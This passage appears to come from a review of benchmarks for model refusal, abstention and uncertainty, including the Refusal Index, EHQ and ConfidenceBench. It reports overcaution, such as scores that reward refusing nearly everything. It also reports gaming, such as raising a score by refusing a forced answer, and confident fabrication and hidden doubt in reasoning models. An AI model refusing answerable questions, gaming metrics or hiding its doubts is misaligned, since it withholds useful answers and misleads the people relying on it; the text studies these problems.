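Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA and used four other sets of questions, on which they report results for five of the models. They began by asking whether the index stays the same when a model's caution changes. Four prompts for the first pass ranged from mild to very cautious, and the worked examples in them showed anything from no refusals to six in ten. For five models on SimpleQA, the table gives the average variation across the prompts, as the standard deviation divided by the mean:

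| Measure | Variation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 39% |
| Share of correct answers | 31% |
| F-score | 22% |
| Attempted accuracy | 19% |
| Refusal Index | 9% |

This supports the claim that a prompt can change how often a model declines without much changing which questions it declines. It is also the best evidence for the copula's bell-curve assumption. Pan and colleagues found that this assumption fitted better on average than three alternatives, but that is weaker evidence because a table with fixed totals has only one free number, which most formulas with an adjustable correlation can match. Agreement across four refusal rates is less likely to happen by chance. The exception was Google's small Gemma-3-12B, whose index varied by 23%. Its published index of 0.25 lies outside its published confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so that estimate deserves little trust.

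They also checked the two-pass shortcut against a method that uses many more samples. They put each question to a model 100 times, recorded how often it chose to answer, and calculated how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. The resulting AUROC correlated with the Refusal Index at 0.85, more closely than with any rival measure. Two passes therefore provide most of the information about a model's refusals that 100 samples do.

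Some of the SimpleQA results are below.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 19% | 38% | 43% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 13% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 26% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 39% | 42% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 60% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.12 |

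Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash are close to real examples of the invented models D and E. Their counts differ by no more than a percentage point, but Mistral's refusals match its errors somewhat better. That gap is much smaller than the one between D and E, and the confidence intervals (0.35 to 0.42 and 0.23 to 0.36) just overlap.

Accuracy explains only about 24% of the variation in the index between models. GPT-4.1 answered almost four times as many questions correctly as Claude Sonnet 4, but its refusals were a much worse guide to which questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues also found no strong relation between the index and model size, and concluded that model family is the best predictor. Anthropic's two Claude models scored highest, at 0.52 each. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would suggest, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored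 lower.

The conclusion about families is based on only a few models from each developer. Scores also vary within families, by 0.18 between the two Gemini models and 0.15 between the two GLM models. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but the study didn't test this by varying any model's training.

The index also fell when the prompt included documents that did not settle the question. Without documents, five models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. They averaged 0.56 with a passage that supported a false statement, 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer, and 0.24 when several documents contradicted one another. Pan and colleagues infer that models identify what they do not know partly from fragments of the answer, and do so less accurately when the context contains none.

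That explanation may be right, but the lower scores also come from a different mix of questions, not only from missing evidence. A model forced to answer a question that has no true answer can't be correct, so Pan and colleagues mixed such questions half and half with the Wikipedia questions. Mistral Large went against the trend, scoring 0.52 when the passage lacked the answer and 0.50 on the Wikipedia questions alone. Even without documents, all five models scored 0.05 to 0.14 higher on the Wikipedia questions than on SimpleQA, so an index from one test is not comparable with an index from another.

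### Judgment and caution in newer models

Psychologists have long separated judgment from caution in a similar way. In signal detection theory, which they use to study how people pick out faint sounds or images, two numbers describe a series of yes-or-no decisions: *d′* measures how well the decisions distinguish cases where the right answer is yes from cases where it is no, and the criterion *c* measures a general leaning towards yes or no. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies both measures to AI agents that receive some tasks they should carry out and others they should decline. The test's designers decide which tasks the agents should decline, so it needs no forced answers.

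Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, *d′* barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion shifted towards acting, from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model declined less but was about as good at telling tasks it should carry out from tasks it should refuse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, *d′* rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion again shifted towards acting. By the standard formulas, those figures imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 9% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 21%, and about 66% of those it should have refused, down from 71%. A refusal count would have shown that GPT-5.5 declined less, but not that it had become better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

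### A good index can hide many falsehoods

The plainest objection to the Refusal Index is that it ignores how many false statements a model makes. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same index, but Mistral gave wrong answers to 38% of the questions and Llama to 13%, a difference that matters to a user who wants to avoid false answers. The published code also gives a model that never refuses the same score, zero, as a model that refuses at random.

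Pan and colleagues designed the index to ignore the refusal rate, because that rate is easier to change than a model's ability to rank questions by difficulty. They want the index to complement accuracy. This is a fair defence of using it to diagnose a model, but it also means that nobody should choose a model by the index alone.

The Refusal Index also ranks models less consistently than the measures Pan and colleagues criticise. They ranked the models under eight conditions, the four SimpleQA prompts and four hallucination tests, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The F-score reached 0.90 and the Refusal Index only 0.47; random rankings would give 0.25. A model's index may stay steady across prompts, but its rank among other models can still change from test to test.

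They reply that the F-score is consistent because it depends on accuracy and refusal rates, which are themselves consistent. A measure that mostly reflects which model knows more will rank models the same way everywhere, without measuring how well they judge when to refuse. To test this, they fitted rising or falling curves that predict each measure from accuracy and refusal rates, then ranked the models on what was left over. After this adjustment, the F-score's consistency fell to 0.39, while the Refusal Index's was 0.49, the highest of any measure.

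The reply succeeds only in part. With the influence of accuracy alone removed, attempted accuracy scored 0.63 and the Refusal Index 0.50. With the influence of refusal rates alone removed, the F-score scored 0.48 and the index 0.35. Even the winning figure of 0.49 is only moderate agreement. Either the index is a noisy measure of a stable ability, or a model's ability to refuse the questions it would get wrong varies from one kind of question to another.

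Noise is partly responsible. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that refusals carry a weaker signal than correct answers, and estimate that the index needs about 25% more questions than attempted accuracy or the F-score to be equally stable. Even on SimpleQA, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 ran from 0.19 to 0.37.

### Whether a forced answer shows what the model knew

The method works only if the answers a model is forced to give in the second pass match those it would have given freely. If they differ, the four-cell table is wrong.

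Pan and colleagues checked this by comparing answers under different prompts, including the prompt that forces an answer. When a model answered a question under both prompts of a pair, the two answers received the same mark more than 90% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is nearly always wrong will usually have both answers marked wrong. Gemma-3-12B was right on about 6% of its attempts, and two runs with that success rate would receive matching marks 89% of the time even on unrelated questions. The check also leaves out the questions that a model declined under one of the two prompts, which are the questions at issue.

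A separate experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) bears on them more directly. It gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If its forced answers show what it would have said, it declined about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, which puts it much closer to E than to D.

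But the forced answers were an imperfect stand-in. When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, its preferred answer, leaving aside the option to abstain, matched its forced answer in only 82% of cases. Kumaran and colleagues also found that its confidence in the various options was less stable on the questions it declined than on those it answered. The forced answers are therefore least reliable on the declined questions, where the method most needs them. The second prompt also warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, which could have led the model to decline for reasons other than ignorance.

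On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a tester would also mistake some lucky guesses for knowledge that the model had withheld. Open questions like those in Pan and colleagues' study make lucky guesses rarer, though a model can still guess a year or a common surname correctly.

There is also a problem when a model refuses again in the second pass, which is meant to force an answer. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely do this, and they mark any such refusal as wrong. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing again. Suppose E did so on 15 of the 20 questions that it could have answered correctly. The table would now show 25 of its 30 refusals as justified, and its index would rise from 0.08 to above 0.7, although E had only withheld more correct answers.

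Pan and colleagues accept that the method suits only models that follow instructions well enough to answer or decline when told to. They also limit it to refusals caused by lack of knowledge and warn that it may not work for refusals on safety grounds. But the first pass doesn't record why a model declined. If a model declined a question on copyright grounds and then did so again, the index would treat it as having correctly judged that it didn't know the answer.

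## The case for asking questions the model cannot know

Forced answers are an imperfect guide to what a model knew when it declined. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking questions the model cannot know the answer to. If the question is about a bookshop that doesn't exist, they don't have to investigate what the model learned in training. Any specific, unqualified description of the shop is a confident substitution. The model should say that it doesn't know the shop, or at least express doubt.

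### From SelfAware to HalluLens

An early test of this kind is SelfAware, which Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidate questions from question-and-answer websites and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. Some concern matters on which scientists disagree, and others ask about the future, personal taste or philosophy. Yin and colleagues added 2,337 answerable questions chosen to resemble the unanswerable ones. Each model's score combined how many unanswerable questions it recognised with how often it was right when it called a question unanswerable. GPT-4 scored 75%, and people scored 85%.

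The answerable questions are an essential control, but some later users of the test leave them out. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, reports only the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

Nobody knows the answers to the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, so a model can decline them without knowing anything about its own limits. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that look more ordinary. Its benchmark, UnknownBench, includes questions about invented animals, medicines and countries, questions with false premises, and real questions with one noun replaced by an invented word. Each set has an answerable control group, and the main score is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the refusal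 rate on answerable ones. GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones, a difference of 53 points. The smallest Llama 2 model, before any training to follow instructions, refused 7.4% and 7.1%, so its few refusals barely depended on whether the question had an answer.

A fixed set of invented names loses its value if the questions end up in training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates new names for each evaluation. In one of its examples, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which doesn't exist, and the model praises its unique collection of novels. The best model tested treated invented things as real in about 11% of cases, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in about 67%.

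### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Missing information can also make an ordinary question unanswerable. A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use this example in *AbstentionBench*, which draws over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Other questions involve false premises, unclear intentions, personal opinions, outdated facts and problems nobody has solved. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, and a caveat or a request for clarification counts as abstaining.

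Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The researchers had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting necessary information, which the models often invented. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this.

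Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3, after successive stages of training and found that it abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. They suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers caused the drop. The result supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to bluff, but only indirectly, because nobody trained a second version of Tülu with a reward for abstaining.

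Two pairs of models are also a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) has since compared six pairs. The instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six. The gap between the two skills was larger in the reasoning models, which also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

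### How the Epistemic Honesty Quotient works

Şenol and colleagues combine several kinds of built-in ignorance in one score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ). Their dataset has 3,000 questions, 750 of each type below. The examples are invented, and the last column gives the share of all 14 models' replies that were correct and unqualified.

| Question type | Example | Correct, unqualified |
|---|---|---|
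| Fabricated entity | "When did the Halvorsen-Pryce Institute of Tidal Physics open?" | 0% (impossible) |
| Event after the training cutoff | "Who won the 2026 men's World Cup?", for a model whose training data ends in January 2026 | 4.8% |
| Hyper-niche fact | "Who was the first mayor of Valga, Estonia?" | 23.6% |
| Missing from the document | An invoice reads "Total due: [REDACTED]", and the question asks for the total | 0% (impossible) |

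A rule-based program labels each reply as an abstention, a hedge, or an unqualified answer that is either *confident correct* or *confident wrong*. The model then states its confidence from 0 to 100. Three sub-scores summarise the results:

- EHQ1, restraint = (abstentions + hedges) / all replies
- EHQ2, hallucination resistance = 1 − (confident wrong / all replies)
- EHQ3, calibration = 1 − expected calibration error, for unqualified answers only

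Şenol and colleagues calculate the expected calibration error by sorting the unqualified answers into ten bands of stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 30 right, and 100 more at 20% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps are 60 points and zero, so the error is 0.30 and EHQ3 is 0.70.

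They leave out abstentions because the confidence models report after abstaining has no consistent meaning. The prompt told models to report 0 if they had given no answer, but the share of abstentions where they did so ranged from 7% to 80%. Some models reported figures such as 95%, which apparently represented confidence in the decision to abstain.

The composite is a weighted average:

EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ1 + 0.45 × EHQ2 + 0.25 × EHQ3

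Claude 5 Sonnet's published sub-scores are 0.7365, 0.8396 and 0.8574. The three terms are therefore 0.221, 0.378 and 0.214. They add up to a composite of 0.813, the highest of any model tested.

### Results from 14 models

The composites ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, and Anthropic's four Claude models took the top four places. Six of the 14 models are below.

| Model | Restraint | Hallucination resistance | Calibration | EHQ |
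|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Şenol and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint of any model they tested, abstaining or hedging on 86% of the questions, but only middling calibration. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on just 28% and gave confident wrong answers to 63%, yet its calibration was the second best. They argue that a model like GPT-5.4-mini makes more assertions but offers a usable signal for deciding which ones to check.

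The evidence for a difference in restraint is much stronger than for one in calibration, where the two models are only 0.05 apart. GPT-5.4-mini got about 12% of its unqualified answers right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 points on average. That gap is small only compared with the other models' gaps. Calibration also doesn't show whether confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. That depends on discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which EHQ doesn't measure. A model that reported 12% confidence for every answer and got 12% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a user find the wrong answers.

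The study also included four pairs of older and newer models from the same family. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few for even a consistent result to reach conventional statistical significance.

### Putting the missing text back

A model might score well on such questions by declining everything. To check this, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing text in 259 of the redacted documents and asked the same questions again. The models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time when the text was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was restored. In 95.8% of the matched pairs, the model did both, so whether it answered depended on whether the document contained the answer.

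The control also shows that low scorers weren't simply bad at reading. GPT-5.4-mini came twelfth on EHQ even though it answered all 259 restored questions correctly. But the restored questions were deliberately easy, and no model got more than five wrong. A harder test of ability might correlate with EHQ, and Şenol and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out.

The other three question types have no such control, and they account for most of the differences between models. Scores on fabricated entities ran from 0.11 to 0.93, compared with 0.38 to 0.76 on redacted documents. A low score on fabricated entities shows that a model invents things, but a high one could mean either that it recognises invented names or that it tends to avoid answering about any unfamiliar name, including real ones. UnknownBench can distinguish these cases because it also includes questions about real animals,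 medicines and countries.

The redacted documents are also an easy case, because "[REDACTED]" marks where information is missing. Real documents usually omit information without a marker. When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted information this way, models often made it up.

### A correct answer scores less than "I don't know"

The restraint and hallucination-resistance scores overlap heavily. A confident wrong answer lowers both, and an abstention or hedge raises both. They differ only by the share of correct unqualified answers:

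EHQ2 − EHQ1 = confident correct / all replies

No unqualified answer to the fabricated and redacted questions can be correct, so the two scores are identical on that half of the dataset. They correlate at 0.99 across the 14 models. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and don't present the scores as independent.

The overlap has an odd consequence for the composite. Leaving calibration aside, each type of reply earns the following credit:

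| Reply | From EHQ1 | From EHQ2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Hedged answer, right or wrong | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Correct, unqualified | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, unqualified | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that knows an obscure fact and states it plainly therefore scores lower than one that says it doesn't know. Claude 5 Sonnet gave correct unqualified answers to about 10% of the questions. If it had hedged all of those answers, these two terms would have added 0.03 more to its score. This scoring would make sense if correct answers could only be lucky guesses, but models answered almost a quarter of the hyper-niche questions correctly and without qualification. Şenol and colleagues chose these facts because they are obscure and don't claim that no model has learned them.

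A model also gets full credit for restraint when it hedges a false answer. Suppose a user asks about the Halvorsen-Pryce Institute, which doesn't exist. A model that replies that it "probably opened in 1987, though I'm not certain" scores as well as one that says it has never heard of the institute, even though the first reply leaves the user believing the institute is real.

A model that refused every question would get perfect scores for restraint and hallucination resistance. Its composite would be undefined, because it would have given no unqualified answers from which to calculate calibration. But a model could still score well by refusing almost everything. If it answered one question correctly with 100% confidence and declined the other 2,999, its composite would be 0.9999. Şenol and colleagues accept that anyone choosing a model also needs to know how it handles questions it can answer.

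Şenol and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and fixed them in advance. They gave hallucination resistance the most weight because they consider an unqualified falsehood the worst outcome, and they suggest that hospitals or law firms might set different weights. Moving just 0.05 of the weight from calibration to restraint would change the top of the table, putting Claude 4.5 Haiku ahead of Claude 5 Sonnet.

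### Labelling errors and missing models

The automatic labels exaggerate the differences between models. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's kappa with the final human labels was only 0.41, or 0.67 when the labels only separated abstentions and hedges from unqualified answers. The program was particularly poor at identifying hedges. On average, its labels understated the models' restraint scores by 0.14.

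This error was about 0.12 smaller for the Claude models than for the others, so the labelling explains some of their lead, but not all of it. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. When Şenol and colleagues recalculated the composites for the sample with human labels, the same four Claude models stayed on top in a different order, and no model moved more than three places.

The study also excluded any response for which the provider reported reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. This put the models on an equal footing, but it removed some newer Gemini models because their reasoning can't be switched off. The scores also don't measure how the models behave when they reason first, which AbstentionBench suggests could make them abstain less.

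Events after the training cutoff raise a different problem. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output inconsistent with a model's training data or with the text it is given. If a model trained until September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, they consider the answer outdated, not a hallucination. EHQ would label the same answer confident wrong. Repeating something that was once true is a milder fault than inventing an institute, though ideally the model should mention that its information may be old.

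Future models may also learn the answers, because the questions are public. The project's PyPI page, *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)*, warns that training on the questions would contaminate later results, and states that the score doesn't establish "honesty as moral intent".

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Even a flawless test of unanswerable questions might show little about ordinary ignorance, where a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes whether a question can be answered from whether a given model will answer it correctly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests whether the same signals reveal both.

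Wagner gave five small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. He sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and replies to unanswerable ones. He measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, rather than a number the model stated. He also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state just before it answered.

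The table shows the range of AUROC values across the five models. AUROC is the probability that a signal correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise.

| Signal | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
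|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Wording of the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Answer confidence gave a fair indication of whether an answer was correct but little indication of whether the question had an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, average confidence differed by about one standard deviation between correct and wrong answers, but by only 0.14 standard deviations between wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers would therefore let through many replies to unanswerable questions unless it also withheld many correct answers.

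The near-perfect scores for internal state on SelfAware should be heavily discounted, because a classifier that saw only which words a question contained reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions are often philosophical or speculative and the answerable ones are mostly trivia, so a model could do well by recognising a style of question. In CREPE, both kinds of question come from the same forum, so it is much harder to tell them apart by their wording, and the internal signal is only moderate.

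Wagner also tested whether a prompt could make models point out false premises. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, while Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. Neither model had explicitly challenged any false premises before, so the prompt would have looked like a great improvement without the control questions, which had sound premises. When Wagner used the internal signal to decide which questions got the instruction, Llama objected to 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound ones.

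A model that scores well on unanswerable questions may not admit ordinary gaps in its knowledge. Wagner trained a classifier to distinguish unanswerable questions from ones the model answered correctly, then applied it to questions the model got wrong. The classifier grouped these with the correctly answered questions. A model that relied on the same signal as the classifier could decline nearly every unanswerable question and still state wrong birthplaces and dates without qualification.

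The type of unanswerable question also matters. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, answer confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The model seems to have been less confident when the name was unfamiliar. Its confidence may not fall in the same way for a real painter whose name is familiar but whose birthplace isn't, so tests with invented names could overstate how well a model detects gaps in its knowledge.

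The EHQ results seem to conflict with Wagner's, but both can be true. Across EHQ's 14 models, scores on fabricated entities correlate at 0.91 with scores on hyper-niche questions, which do have answers. This correlation compares whole models, and a generally cautious model will decline more questions of both kinds. It doesn't show that any one model can tell which obscure facts it has learned. Wagner's evidence is about differences between questions within a model. His models were also small, and larger ones may be better at judging what they know.

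Questions the model cannot know the answer to are therefore best for catching fabrication. If a model describes the Storyhouse bookshop in detail, a tester knows without further testing that it made the details up. To find out whether the model also recognises gaps in its knowledge of real things, the tester still needs ordinary questions, including some that the model gets right, and a method such as the Refusal Index to compare its refusals with its errors.

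## The case for grading expressed uncertainty

Under net scores and the Refusal Index, a model either answers a question or declines it. Yona and colleagues argued in 2026 that this is a false choice, because a model can also answer and say how sure it is. In their view, the fault in a hallucination is the model's failure to express uncertainty. If the model offers a wrong answer as a guess, they see it as a hypothesis that the user can check.

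Yona and colleagues' main example is a set of answers that a model holds with 60% confidence. Suppose there are 100 of these answers and 60 are right. If the model abstains on all of them, it makes no false statements, but the user loses 60 correct answers. If it states them all as fact, the user gets 40 errors stated as confidently as the 60 correct answers. If it puts "I think" in front of each one, the user still gets the 60 correct answers and knows that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hunches, even though the doctor doesn't know everything.

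The hedge is useful only if the model can't identify which 40 answers are wrong, since otherwise it could decline those and state the rest. Yona and colleagues think models mostly can't identify their wrong answers, and in their simulation a model under a strict limit on errors loses about half of its correct answers.

Neither SimpleQA's grades nor the Epistemic Honesty Quotient checks whether a hedge was as strong as it should have been.

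### Two standards for a hedge

Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to its answer that a minor painter was born in Odense. The model is calibrated if 60% of all the answers it gives at that confidence are correct. Its uncertainty is faithful if its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. If a tester asks the question many times, about 40% of the model's answers should contradict "Odense".

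*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed the second standard, faithfulness, partly because it is easier for a model to meet. A model that can't tell its true statements from its false ones can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which is useless to the reader. It can still be faithful, because faithfulness depends on how much its answers vary, and in principle the model always has access to that information.

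### How the faithfulness score works

A second language model acts as the grader. It picks out each assertion in a reply and estimates its decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the assertion judging only from the reply. The testers then sample 20 more answers to the same question. The model's intrinsic confidence is the share of these that do not contradict the assertion. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so a difference in detail does not count as doubt. The score for a reply is

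faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average runs over the assertions in the reply.

Suppose that 8 of the 20 new answers about the painter name a town other than Odense, so that confidence is 0.6. With invented but plausible figures for decisiveness, three possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Odense" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
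| "Probably Odense" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "I really have no idea, but maybe Odense" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Excessive hedging costs as much as bluffing, and the scores would be the same wherever the painter was born.

With a plain average over many replies, a model that never hedges would get a faithfulness score equal to its average confidence, so one that is nearly always confident would get a misleadingly high score. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on it.

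### Results since 2024

The 2024 study tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt they scored 0.52 to 0.57, because they expressed no doubt even when their answers varied considerably. Prompts that asked for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but most results stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated answers that varied as fact.

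*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. When not asked to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The most effective prompts told a model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts with only the examples raised it to 0.69, and prompts with only the statement about the model's ability raised it to 0.72.

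The same study shows that the two standards can diverge in practice. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method that other researchers designed to improve calibration, cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

Training has produced the largest gains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to attach a confidence number to every sentence. The models received a higher reward when the number matched the consistency of their sampled answers. Among the replies that scored well, training gave extra weight to those where the model had also correctly predicted how faithful its numbers would be. A separate model then turned the numbers into phrases.

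Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.84 when it expressed uncertainty in numbers and to 0.82 when it used words. Much larger models given only a *MetaFaith* prompt scored lower, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70. These figures use a revised score, cMFG*, which works better for models whose confidence stays in a narrow range, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results. The training also rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. Still, the models trained only on PopQA questions and improved on all ten datasets, including mathematics.

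Reasoning models are harder to assess. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the steps of a model's written reasoning, where earlier work had scored answers. It compared an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the second model's wording was less decisive (0.46, down from 0.80), but its internal confidence, estimated from its hidden states and word probabilities, was slightly higher (0.89, up from 0.84). Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

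Gani and colleagues also found that which model is more faithful can depend on how one measures confidence. DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful than QwQ-32B by two measures based on the models' internals, but slightly less faithful by repeated sampling. A small difference in faithfulness means little if the methods give different estimates of a model's confidence.

### Why calibration is not enough

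Calibration has a different weakness, already seen in the Epistemic Honesty Quotient. A model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between its right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time.

Compare that model, F, with another invented model, G. Both answer 100 questions and get 60 right. G reports 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It reports 30% confidence in the other 50, and 15 of those are right.

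| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A user of G can rely on the first 50 answers and catch 35 of the 40 errors by checking the rest, while a user of F would have to check every answer.

The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model minimises its expected score by reporting its own estimate of the probability that its answer is right, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Unlike calibration error, the score also rewards discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

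### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built their benchmark, published in July 2026, around this score. Besides the word-lookup questions, it has 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic and facts that a model could not know. One of these asks for the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model took the test three times. A refusal counts as a random letter with 25% confidence, so that a model can't improve its score by skipping hard questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% every time would score 0.1875.

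The table shows five of the 15 models and a volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, is the Brier score each would have had if it had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model F does.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
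| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Opus's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers to trust. The volunteer's was the best guide of all, though one person is limited evidence for comparing people with models. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was so misleading that a user would have done better to ignore it and assume that every answer had a 55% chance of being right.

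ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their Brier scores can't support this, since the two leaders differ only beyond the third decimal place and that score mixes accuracy with calibration. A smoothed measure of calibration error supports it better, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini.

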